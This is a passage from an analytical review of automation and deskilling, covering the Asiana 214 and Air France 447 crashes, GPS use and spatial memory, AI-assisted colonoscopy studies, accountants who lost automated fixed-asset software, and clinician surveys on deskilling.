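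The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes how the aircraft came in too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, an autopilot mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

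The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb but also switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, which leaves engine power wherever the pilot has set it. The autothrottle was still on but no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. HOLD appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed.

Cox, one of the investigators, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing designed HOLD to let a pilot adjust the power without first turning the autothrottle off. Normally the autothrottle also activates by itself to restore the speed if the aircraft gets too slow. It does not do this in HOLD, but the pilot flying thought it always would.

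The crew then came close to restoring speed control by accident. The autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, according to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation to the board. The crew switched them in an order that always left one on.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots and almost at the right height. But its engines were idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon such an approach. They continued, and the speed kept falling. According to Rosenkrans, the supervising captain took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying the aircraft took at least 24. The captain added power 28 seconds after the speed had dropped below 137 knots. By then the aircraft was below 100 feet and too slow to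 climb away.

The NTSB said the crash was probably caused by the crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It said the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot contributed, as did inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. It wrote that the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the system, and that both a simpler design and better training could reduce such errors. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls airspeed and to use the results to help manufacturers make their systems more intuitive.

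The board also criticised Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible. It concluded that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have recognised the falling speed and added power. According to GBH, Asiana acknowledged that the crew had failed to monitor and maintain the airspeed, but argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain the proper speed even in HOLD mode.

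The crew could have checked the result without understanding any of this, by glancing at the airspeed display. In the cost-benefit model, a check is worthwhile only if an error seems likely enough. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle always prevents dangerously low speed sees almost no chance of such an error, so he has little reason to look. A pilot who knew that he did not understand the autothrottle might have watched the speed more closely.

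A better understanding might still not have saved the flight. The pilots were tired and busy, and in Parasuraman and colleagues' laboratory work, participants with a heavy workload missed failures even though they held no such false belief. Cox argues that the crew should have corrected the speed first, whatever had made it drop, and that they would have landed safely if they had added normal power at 500 feet.

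Accounts differ on whether anyone had told the pilot about the exception. Cox writes that an instructor had taught it to the pilot's class, but a columnist for Informa Markets who helped conclude the investigation writes that the instructor did not understand it. If Cox is right, the pilot forgot or never absorbed what he had heard, much as Lubold and colleagues' pilots forgot how their automation worked; if the columnist is right, he never had the information. Many of the other Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed shared his misunderstanding.

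The accident is also weak evidence of deskilling. The pilot had never before flown a visual approach in a real 777 without electronic guidance on height. According to Rosenkrans, William Bramble, another of the investigators, told a safety conference that the mental part of this skill can fade because pilots rely on such guidance. But this pilot had never built up the skill on the 777. He also failed to trim the aircraft (adjust it so that he did not have to keep pulling on the control column), possibly because he had come from an Airbus that did not require it. Because he was already pulling hard, he was less likely to notice that he had to pull harder as the speed fell.

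### Mode confusion and a sudden takeover

Pilots had struggled with automatic modes long before this crash. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots use and understand the flight management system. They titled one chapter after a question a confused pilot might ask, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

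*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* gives three sources of such problems: people misidentify the current mode, do not understand how it behaves, or have trouble predicting what will happen. All three occurred on Asiana 214. The crew missed the change to HOLD, the pilot flying did not know how it worked, and he expected flight level change to take the aircraft down. Sarter's later review, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, lists poor system feedback and inadequate mental models among the main contributors.

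In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya after a similar confusion, killing 264 people. According to Gillen, the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing while he was trying to land. The crew reduced power by hand and then switched on the autopilot, without realising that it was adjusting the tail to raise the nose. These systems followed fixed rules that an engineer could have explained completely, but they were opaque to the pilots who had to act on them within seconds.

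More recent work suggests that the problem remains. Barshi traces such "automation surprises" from 1989 to work published in 2024. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, finds that cockpit automation often lacks transparency and explainability, and can increase pilots' workload and reduce their awareness in critical situations.

The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation authority, covers the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the BEA, as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the two copilots at the controls then destabilised the aircraft with inappropriate inputs. They raised the nose until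 the aircraft stalled. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that all 228 people on board died.

On Asiana 214, automatic speed control stopped while the pilots believed it was still working. On Air France 447, the automation disconnected and the pilots had to deal with an unusual fault at once, the kind of takeover that worried Bainbridge. Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar airspeed fault, and 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning at least once. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, which was the correct response on Air France 447 too, though only five added power. The Air France copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so the crash may have happened more because they never learned this skill than because they lost it.

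### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study flights that crashed, not the many on which crews handled the same problem well. Gillen mentions two serious instrument failures in ten years at one airline in his study, and both crews landed safely. The Asiana instructor who Cox says taught the HOLD exception had encountered it himself on several approaches, evidently without crashing. Working out how dangerous a misunderstanding is requires cases like these, but they rarely lead to a detailed public report.

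Accident reports can show how often crews relied too much on automation in accidents but not how often they did so on safe flights, so the reports cannot show on their own whether overreliance is linked to accidents. In an invented example, investigators find overreliance in 60 percent of accidents. If it also occurs on 60 percent of safe flights, it has no statistical link with accidents. If it occurs on only 5 percent of safe flights, the link is very strong.

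Investigators also have to judge what would have happened under different conditions. The NTSB reasonably concluded that more manual practice would most likely have helped the Asiana pilot, but that conclusion cannot be tested. Fatigue, stress and confusion over who was in charge all affected the same few minutes of flight, so investigators cannot determine how much difference practice alone would have made.

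Automation has also prevented accidents, but accident reports cover only those that happened. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the Asiana crew had "over-relied on automated systems" without fully understanding how they interacted, but also that "automation has made aviation safer", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports. Manual skill can decline while safety improves, as in Gan and Gan's model. But falling accident rates alone cannot show how much automation contributed, because engines, training and air traffic control have improved over the same decades.

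## Satellite navigation and the sense of direction

The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had the most trouble navigating without the flight management computer. Drivers who use satellite navigation (GPS) have handed over much the same work. GPS is a good case for separating opacity from automation because most users know roughly what the device does, which is to find a fast route and tell them where to turn.

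### What turn-by-turn guidance takes over

Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025) explain in *This is not the way* that to find their way, people need to know where they are, which direction they are facing and where they want to go. People also have to choose a route and recognise each turn. A phone with turn-by-turn directions tracks their position, picks the route and announces the turns, so they only have to follow instructions.

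These drivers also have less reason to build a mental map. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) distinguishes two ways of learning a route. With spatial memory, which depends on a part of the brain called the hippocampus, people learn where landmarks are in relation to each other. With a stimulus-response strategy, they learn an action for each cue, such as turning left at the church. This works well on a familiar route but is less flexible. Following GPS resembles the second strategy. In a brain-imaging study the paper cites, people had less activity in the hippocampus when they were told where to turn than when they decided for themselves.

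GPS could keep people from learning the particular place where they use it, or it could make them worse at learning any new place. An experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) found the first effect. People who walked six routes with GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and drawing the routes than people whom an experimenter had first guided along them. Only the second effect is deskilling, and detecting it requires taking people with different histories of GPS use to a new place and testing them there without GPS.

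### Fifty drivers, and thirteen who came back

Dahmani and Bohbot ran such a test on 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers explored two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In the first maze, they saw paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. After the second maze, the drivers drew a map of it and described the landmarks they had noticed and used.

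About three years later, 13 of them repeated the tests. A negative number in the table's middle column means that heavier users scored lower, and a negative number in the right-hand column means that their scores declined more. Asterisks mark the results reported as statistically significant.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS use and score (50 drivers) | GPS use since the first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
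|---|---|---|
| First test with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Second test with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The correlations among the 50 drivers are weak. A correlation of −0.22 means that lifetime GPS use accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. Heavier users also learned both mazes about as quickly as lighter users.

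The follow-up correlations are larger but very uncertain. The true correlation behind the −0.68 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. The paper used one-tailed intervals, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary 95 percent interval for the map drawings would run from about −0.85 to 0.12, which includes zero. The two columns are also inconsistent on the tests with new pairs. Lifetime use correlated with scores on only the first of these tests, while later use correlated with decline on only the second.

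Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline, rather than the reverse, because heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability, since they did not correlate with any score in the second maze, and people who rated themselves higher did slightly worse on the tests with new pairs. Heavier users could therefore have been poorer navigators without knowing it.

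The follow-up is better evidence of cause, because the analysis adjusted for each driver's starting score and earlier GPS use. A low starting score therefore can't easily explain a later decline. But something else might have affected both GPS use and scores over those three years, and 13 people are too few to rule this out. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, and many of the original drivers had moved away or were unreachable. All 13 who returned had used GPS since the first test, so there was no comparison group without it. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions, although the title of their paper states the effect as a fact. Their result justifies a larger study but doesn't establish that GPS causes the decline.

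### Whether poor navigators choose GPS

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

These effects are small. If GPS use and knowledge both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.18 would put about 56 percent of the half of people who use GPS most in the less knowledgeable half of the population, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

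All five correlational studies found that people who used GPS more knew less about their environment. In the six experiments, researchers compared people using GPS with people using another aid or none. Two found that GPS users learned less, two that they learned more, and two no difference. The evidence of harm is therefore most consistent in the correlational studies, which are less able than experiments to show whether GPS caused it. The two experiments that favoured GPS are weak. In one, people could still use GPS during the test, and in the other the benefit appeared in only one part of the map drawings. Miola and colleagues judged 69 percent of all the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

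The wayfinding result provides little evidence about retained skill, because in eight of the nine experiments people had GPS on while researchers measured their performance. In the ninth, people spent about three hours a week for three months wearing glasses that displayed GPS directions, and their wayfinding did not change significantly. This experiment is the closest of the nine to one that could settle the question, but Miola and colleagues rated it as having a high risk of bias.

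A negative correlation could also arise from reverse causation, because people who get lost easily use GPS more. Reverse causation can occur together with skill loss, since poor navigators might rely on GPS, get less practice and become even worse.

Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found signs of such a choice. They asked 249 young adults how often they used different GPS functions in more and less familiar places. People used turn-by-turn directions less as places became more familiar. The function they used most was checking travel time and traffic, which people can't know from memory even in places they know perfectly. Those with a poor self-rated sense of direction used turn-by-turn directions more (0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.64 for the others), but reduced their use in familiar places to a similar degree. If these reports are accurate, people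 sensibly rely on GPS most where their own knowledge is weakest.

Topete and colleagues also had 61 of the participants learn the layout of a virtual campus. People who said they depended more on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34), but how often they used turn-by-turn directions did not correlate significantly with performance (−0.23). The dependence questions measure how much people feel they need GPS, and people who have trouble learning layouts have good reason to feel that way, so the first correlation could arise even if using GPS does not weaken the skill.

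Ishikawa tried to separate the two explanations in a 2019 study in *The Professional Geographer*. According to Topete and colleagues, the study found that people who had used in-car navigation more were worse at wayfinding and remembering routes, even after accounting for their spatial aptitude and self-rated sense of direction. But it used only three trials to measure navigation.

*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older drivers who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on a navigation test. GPS use may therefore depend more on confidence than on ability. These drivers may have developed their skills before GPS became common, so the result may not apply to people who have used it since they learned to drive.

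The largest of these studies found no correlation between people's reliance on GPS and their performance in Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players look at a map and then steer a boat to find sea creatures. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes the study, by Yavuz and colleagues, in which 822 Americans played the game. A correlation of −0.18 would almost certainly have shown up in a sample this large. But the game tests how well people use a map in a new place, and GPS might weaken learning from one's own movements without affecting map reading. A loss of skill could also be hidden if good navigators travel more and so use GPS more.

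Surveys of people who supervise AI systems have the same problem, because the least skilled reviewers may have relied on the AI most from the start. Testing the same people repeatedly would help. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* (2026) describes a cheap way to measure navigation skill repeatedly. Several times a day for two weeks, people point their phones toward what they think is north, and the compass records the error. Two weeks is too short for skills to fade, but researchers could use the same method over several years.

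### Maps with and without arrows

Experiments that randomly assign people to different aids avoid the problem that people usually choose their own. Dey, Karahalios and Fu (2018), in *Getting There and Beyond*, gave 32 people a tablet to guide them around one floor of a university building they had never visited. Eight people used each of four displays. Two of the displays showed a floor plan, one with an arrow showing when to turn and the other with the person's position instead. After four guided walks, participants had to find three places without the tablet.

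People with the arrow finished the first walk in 4 minutes 15 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 30 seconds for the others. Times on the other three walks did not differ significantly, so after a little practice both maps guided people about equally well. But those who had seen their position made fewer mistakes when they drew the path they had taken.

The better recall with the map without the arrow does not establish that the arrow stopped people from learning, because that map also showed the user's position and the map with the arrow did not. Either difference could explain the result. Gajos and Mamykina, who took the idea for their explanation-only experiment from this study, incorrectly describe both maps as showing the position.

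Dey, Fu and Karahalios (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of the Combination of Navigation Tools*, separated the two by comparing a map that showed only the user's position with one that also had the arrow. They tested 60 people, 15 per display. The table combines the map results from both experiments.

| Test | Arrow only (2018) | Position only (2018) | Position only (2019) | Position and arrow (2019) |
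|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in pointing to landmarks | 39.16° | 32.46° | 31.33° | 22.04° |
| Mistakes in drawing the path | 6.87 | 3.87 | 3.79 | 1.95 |
| Quality of floor plan drawn (out of 5) | 3.43 | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| Places found without the tablet (out of 3) | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.82 | 1.92 |

Adding the arrow to a map that already showed people's position improved their memory of landmarks and paths, the opposite of what we would expect if people learn more when they have to choose the turns themselves. A simpler explanation for the 2018 result is that the position marker traced people's path on the map as they walked, and they then had to draw that path in the test. *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation* (2026) raises a similar concern about earlier research, where people may have learned directly from labelled maps rather than from moving around.

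How well people found places without the tablet did not differ statistically significantly between the maps. With eight or fifteen people per group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. But this test is the closest to unaided performance, and it provides no clear evidence that removing arrows from a map helps.

The results for displays with a live camera picture support the original idea better. In the 2018 experiment, people whose display had an arrow later found an average of 2.00 of the three places. Those who had a dial pointing towards the destination, and so chose the turns themselves, found 2.75. In 2019, Dey and colleagues combined the arrow and the dial. People with the combined display found 2.40 places and those with the dial alone found 2.68, but the difference was not significant. Most people with the combined display soon ignored either the arrow or the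 dial.

### Attention to the surroundings

Navigation aids can also impair learning by drawing attention away from the surroundings. In an experiment by Gardony and colleagues that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, the aid gave people the distance and direction to their target but left the turns to them. Their spatial memory still suffered, apparently because they had to divide their attention. Many of the map users in Dey and colleagues' 2019 experiment said that following the app kept them from looking around, and twelve were surprised to learn afterwards that the floor had a second lift.

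In a second round of that experiment, the researchers added a camera picture and a direction dial to the map, position marker and arrow. People with this display later found an average of 2.72 of the three places, compared with 1.84 for a new group without the additions. The display still told people where to turn, so guidance doesn't have to prevent learning. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified navigation instructions for spatial navigation assistance systems*, also found that people could learn about a virtual city while following directions if the researchers changed the instructions.

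Looking at the surroundings may not be enough, however. In *Actionable Guidance Outperforms Map and Compass Cues in Demanding Immersive VR Wayfinding* (2026), people's gaze spread more widely over a virtual environment when they followed an arrow than when they used a small map or a compass. But participants described finding their way by remembered routes or landmarks 39 times when they had no aid, and only 3 to 15 times with each aid. More information does not necessarily help either. Yüksel and colleagues found that cues showing people which direction they were facing did not improve their learning.

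### What this means for opacity

When GPS weakens people's navigation skills, the opacity of its algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. Few users could explain the algorithm, but they know what it is for and can easily tell whether they have arrived. They can still fail to learn the way because they follow the device's decisions instead of making their own, or because the device distracts them.

A bare arrow is opaque in a narrower sense, because it doesn't show how a turn fits into the whole route. People who had only the arrow made 6.87 mistakes on average when drawing their path, and those who also saw their position made 1.95. These figures come from different experiments, but the comparison is reasonable because the groups that saw only their position scored almost the same in both. Showing how a recommendation fits into the whole may therefore help people learn, even when the device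 still chooses.

Becoming a worse navigator may matter little to a city driver whose phone nearly always works. But Dahmani and Bohbot note that in parts of northern Canada the most direct route may be dangerous, and that GPS does not take this into account. Inuit travellers traditionally read the wind and the patterns of snowdrifts to find their way. Someone who has lost that skill could understand exactly how a GPS device chose a route and still not see that the route was unsafe.

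## Doctors and accountants after the automated aid is removed

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how well doctors at four Polish clinics worked without AI before and after they started using it. Unlike drivers, who choose when to use GPS, these doctors had AI assistance or not depending on the date.

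### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021, as part of a trial of AI in cancer screening, the clinics introduced a system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The equipment automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others, including for patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening. The study covers only these diagnostic patients. It compares roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were getting used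 to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Examinations with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After it | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After it | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The odds of finding an adenoma, adjusted for patients' age and sex, were 31 percent lower. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), and cancer in eight patients compared with six. The growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

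Assignment by date makes the days with AI and the days without it comparable after the introduction, but the main finding depends on comparing the autumn with the winter. Anything else that changed at the clinics between those seasons could have contributed to the drop, and the study had no clinics without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

### Lost skill or a changed habit

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The 734 examinations with AI average only about 39 per doctor, plus some of the examinations left out at the start. The doctors also did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice.

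They may instead have changed how they search. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI marked the polyps. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to waiting for a mark might search less thoroughly when the AI is off.

Two published letters about the study describe such a change in different ways. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it skill reallocation, meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried, because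 they think doctors using AI look for its marks rather than for polyps, and that trainees might never learn to search properly.

Budzyń and colleagues attribute the drop to people's tendency to rely too much on such systems and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without them. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Both statements describe disengagement more than deskilling, despite the paper's title. The study did not measure motivation or attention, so this explanation is a guess. It also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were searching less.

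### Different patients and a busier schedule

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani suggests that a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. But some of the extra examinations presumably replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of examinations in the study.

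A study of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, gives some evidence against tiredness as the cause. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4 percent of their first three examinations of the day and 40.9 percent of later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9 to 39.9 percent, perhaps because the repeated alerts tired them. However, the study compared examinations within a day, so it doesn't show how a busy winter affects detection.

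The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients aged 60 or over. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that differences between the patients probably still affected the result. Zhou also notes that it is unclear from Budzyń and colleagues' paper whether the date alone decided which of the later patients were examined without AI.

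Detection without AI fell by very different amounts at the four clinics. It fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at one and from 29.4 to 21.0 percent at another. The paper's figures imply smaller falls at the other two, from 22.9 to 19.0 percent and from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could partly be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the clinics with the highest initial rates fell furthest, but it explains less well why all four fell.

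The results on days with AI are the best reason to doubt that lost skill fully explains the drop in detection. An earlier randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4 to about 34 percent, but they reached only 25.3 percent with AI. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be chance, but if the AI helped at all, something else was lowering detection on those days too. Either patients with fewer adenomas or doctors who had become less careful in general would have that effect.

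The AI may also have helped less than it did in the trial. When Zhou's hospital tried a similar device, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with it and 41.8 percent without it.

Twenty randomised trials found that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, part of this benefit could be an illusion, because the comparison group would be performing below its normal standard. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in the comparison group of each trial had used AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

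### Norway and Japan

Two larger studies have since found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure does not require a laboratory result.

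| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish drop, but not against a smaller one.

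Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any harm might therefore disappear once the AI is gone, as we would expect from a changed habit but not from a lost skill. If the effect is temporary, the two studies, both of which Mori worked on, are consistent. But the experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no habit to unlearn.

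The result is less reassuring for the inexperienced doctors than it looks. Their last period came on average 17 months after their first, so they might be expected to improve with practice, but they barely did once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. Doctors who trained without AI might have improved more, but the study had no such comparison group, so it cannot rule out never-skilling. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

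*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. The 53 doctors (a count from *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) did not get worse at working without AI. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed improved, while the others stayed about the same.

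These doctors kept alternating between the two kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days, so timing can't explain why the results differ. Three years is also long enough for a skill to fade. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by directing them to trivial growths. However, the hospital did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers. If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate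 is a poor measure of AI's effect on doctors, because it counts tiny and dangerous growths equally.

### Whether opacity contributed

The polyp detectors mark suspected polyps without explanation, but doctors can easily check the marks. The drop in the Polish study occurred on days when doctors worked without these marks, so opacity could have contributed only indirectly, through habits they formed on the other days. None of these studies compared the system with one that provided explanations.

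Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible remedy, and van de Sande and colleagues want systems to show the visual basis for each mark. These changes might help a doctor decide whether a marked spot is a polyp, but they would not help much with finding polyps the system has not marked or with searching carefully when the system is off.

It might help more to know where the system is weak. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI helps less, or less consistently, with sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer, than with ordinary adenomas. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current devices do not warn doctors when part of the bowel lining has been left out of view. A doctor who doesn't know about these gaps cannot compensate by searching harder in the right places. The Polish study did not count serrated lesions, and Budzyń, Romańczyk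 and Mori agree in their reply that the drop might have been larger if it had, because these lesions take more effort to find.

### Accountants who lost their software

The Polish doctors used AI for three months and kept practising without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines accountants who had done hardly any of their fixed-asset accounting by hand for more than a decade. They worked at a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. Fixed assets are things such as machinery that a company uses for years. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life, which affects the company's taxes. At this firm, specialised software did these calculations automatically.

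In 2015, the firm replaced both this software and its general accounting system with a single new system that did not automate fixed assets by default. The accountants now had to calculate the figures themselves, usually in a spreadsheet. Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the firm expected any fixed-asset accountant to be able to do the work without the system.

The accountants could not complete the process without the software, which caused major problems for clients. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had to relearn complicated procedures while doing much more manual work, and they thought they were likely to make mistakes. Accountants can be personally liable for errors in tax reports, so they had remained responsible for work they no longer fully understood.

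The loss of skill had gone unnoticed because nobody had to do the calculations as long as the software produced the right figures. Penttinen recalls in Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI* that the researchers learned of it by chance, when someone at the company mentioned that it had removed the system.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains that as the accountants relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Each change made them more dependent on the software. The firm also became complacent, so neither the workers nor their managers recognised the problem. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

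The software followed accounting rules that people could look up, but it was opaque in practice because it didn't show users the intermediate steps. Checking a figure properly would have meant redoing the calculation, which is much more work than looking at a marked polyp. Opacity may therefore have mattered more here than in colonoscopy. But the accountants would have lost practice even if the software had displayed every step, and the case has no comparison that could separate the effect of opacity from that of lost practice.

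The evidence also differs in kind, because the 2018 paper is based on 18 interviews with 16 people, conducted more than a year after the firm made its decision. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the researchers relied on what people remembered. Some of the accountants strongly disliked the change, which may have biased what they said. They were also learning an unfamiliar system, so not every difficulty was a sign of lost skill. Still, accountants being unable to do a routine part of their job is much harder to explain away than a six-point drop in detection.

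Studies of other office systems have produced mixed evidence on how common such losses are. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had long used computerised decision aids knew less about their subject, but they also cite a study that found no deskilling from enterprise resource planning software. In another study, employees knew less about the task and more about the system, which works well only while the system is available.

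### What clinicians fear

Many clinicians worry about losing skills. In March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 203 American doctors and 152 nurses for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), and 77 percent of the doctors and 70 percent of the nurses were concerned about deskilling. With samples of this size, the gap could be due to chance. Deskilling was also a top concern in the American Medical Association's February 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 clinicians, according to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026).

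These surveys measure concern about skill loss rather than the loss itself. Sixty-eight percent of patients shared the concern, though they have no clinical skills to lose, so much of it may come from public discussion rather than from anything clinicians have noticed in their own work. Clinicians may also judge their own skills poorly, as the airline pilots in Gillen's study did.

In the same survey, 73 percent of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell, without consulting another source, whether an AI's answer was clinically valid. Since 74 percent of all clinicians were concerned about deskilling, at least 47 percent were both confident and concerned. These clinicians may worry more about their future skills, or their colleagues' skills, than about their own current ability.

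Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) describes deskilling as growing overreliance on AI that reduces clinicians' skills and their ability to spot bad recommendations, so someone worried only about overreliance could reasonably have said yes. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, which, according to the report, is one of the reference databases clinicians use to check AI's answers.

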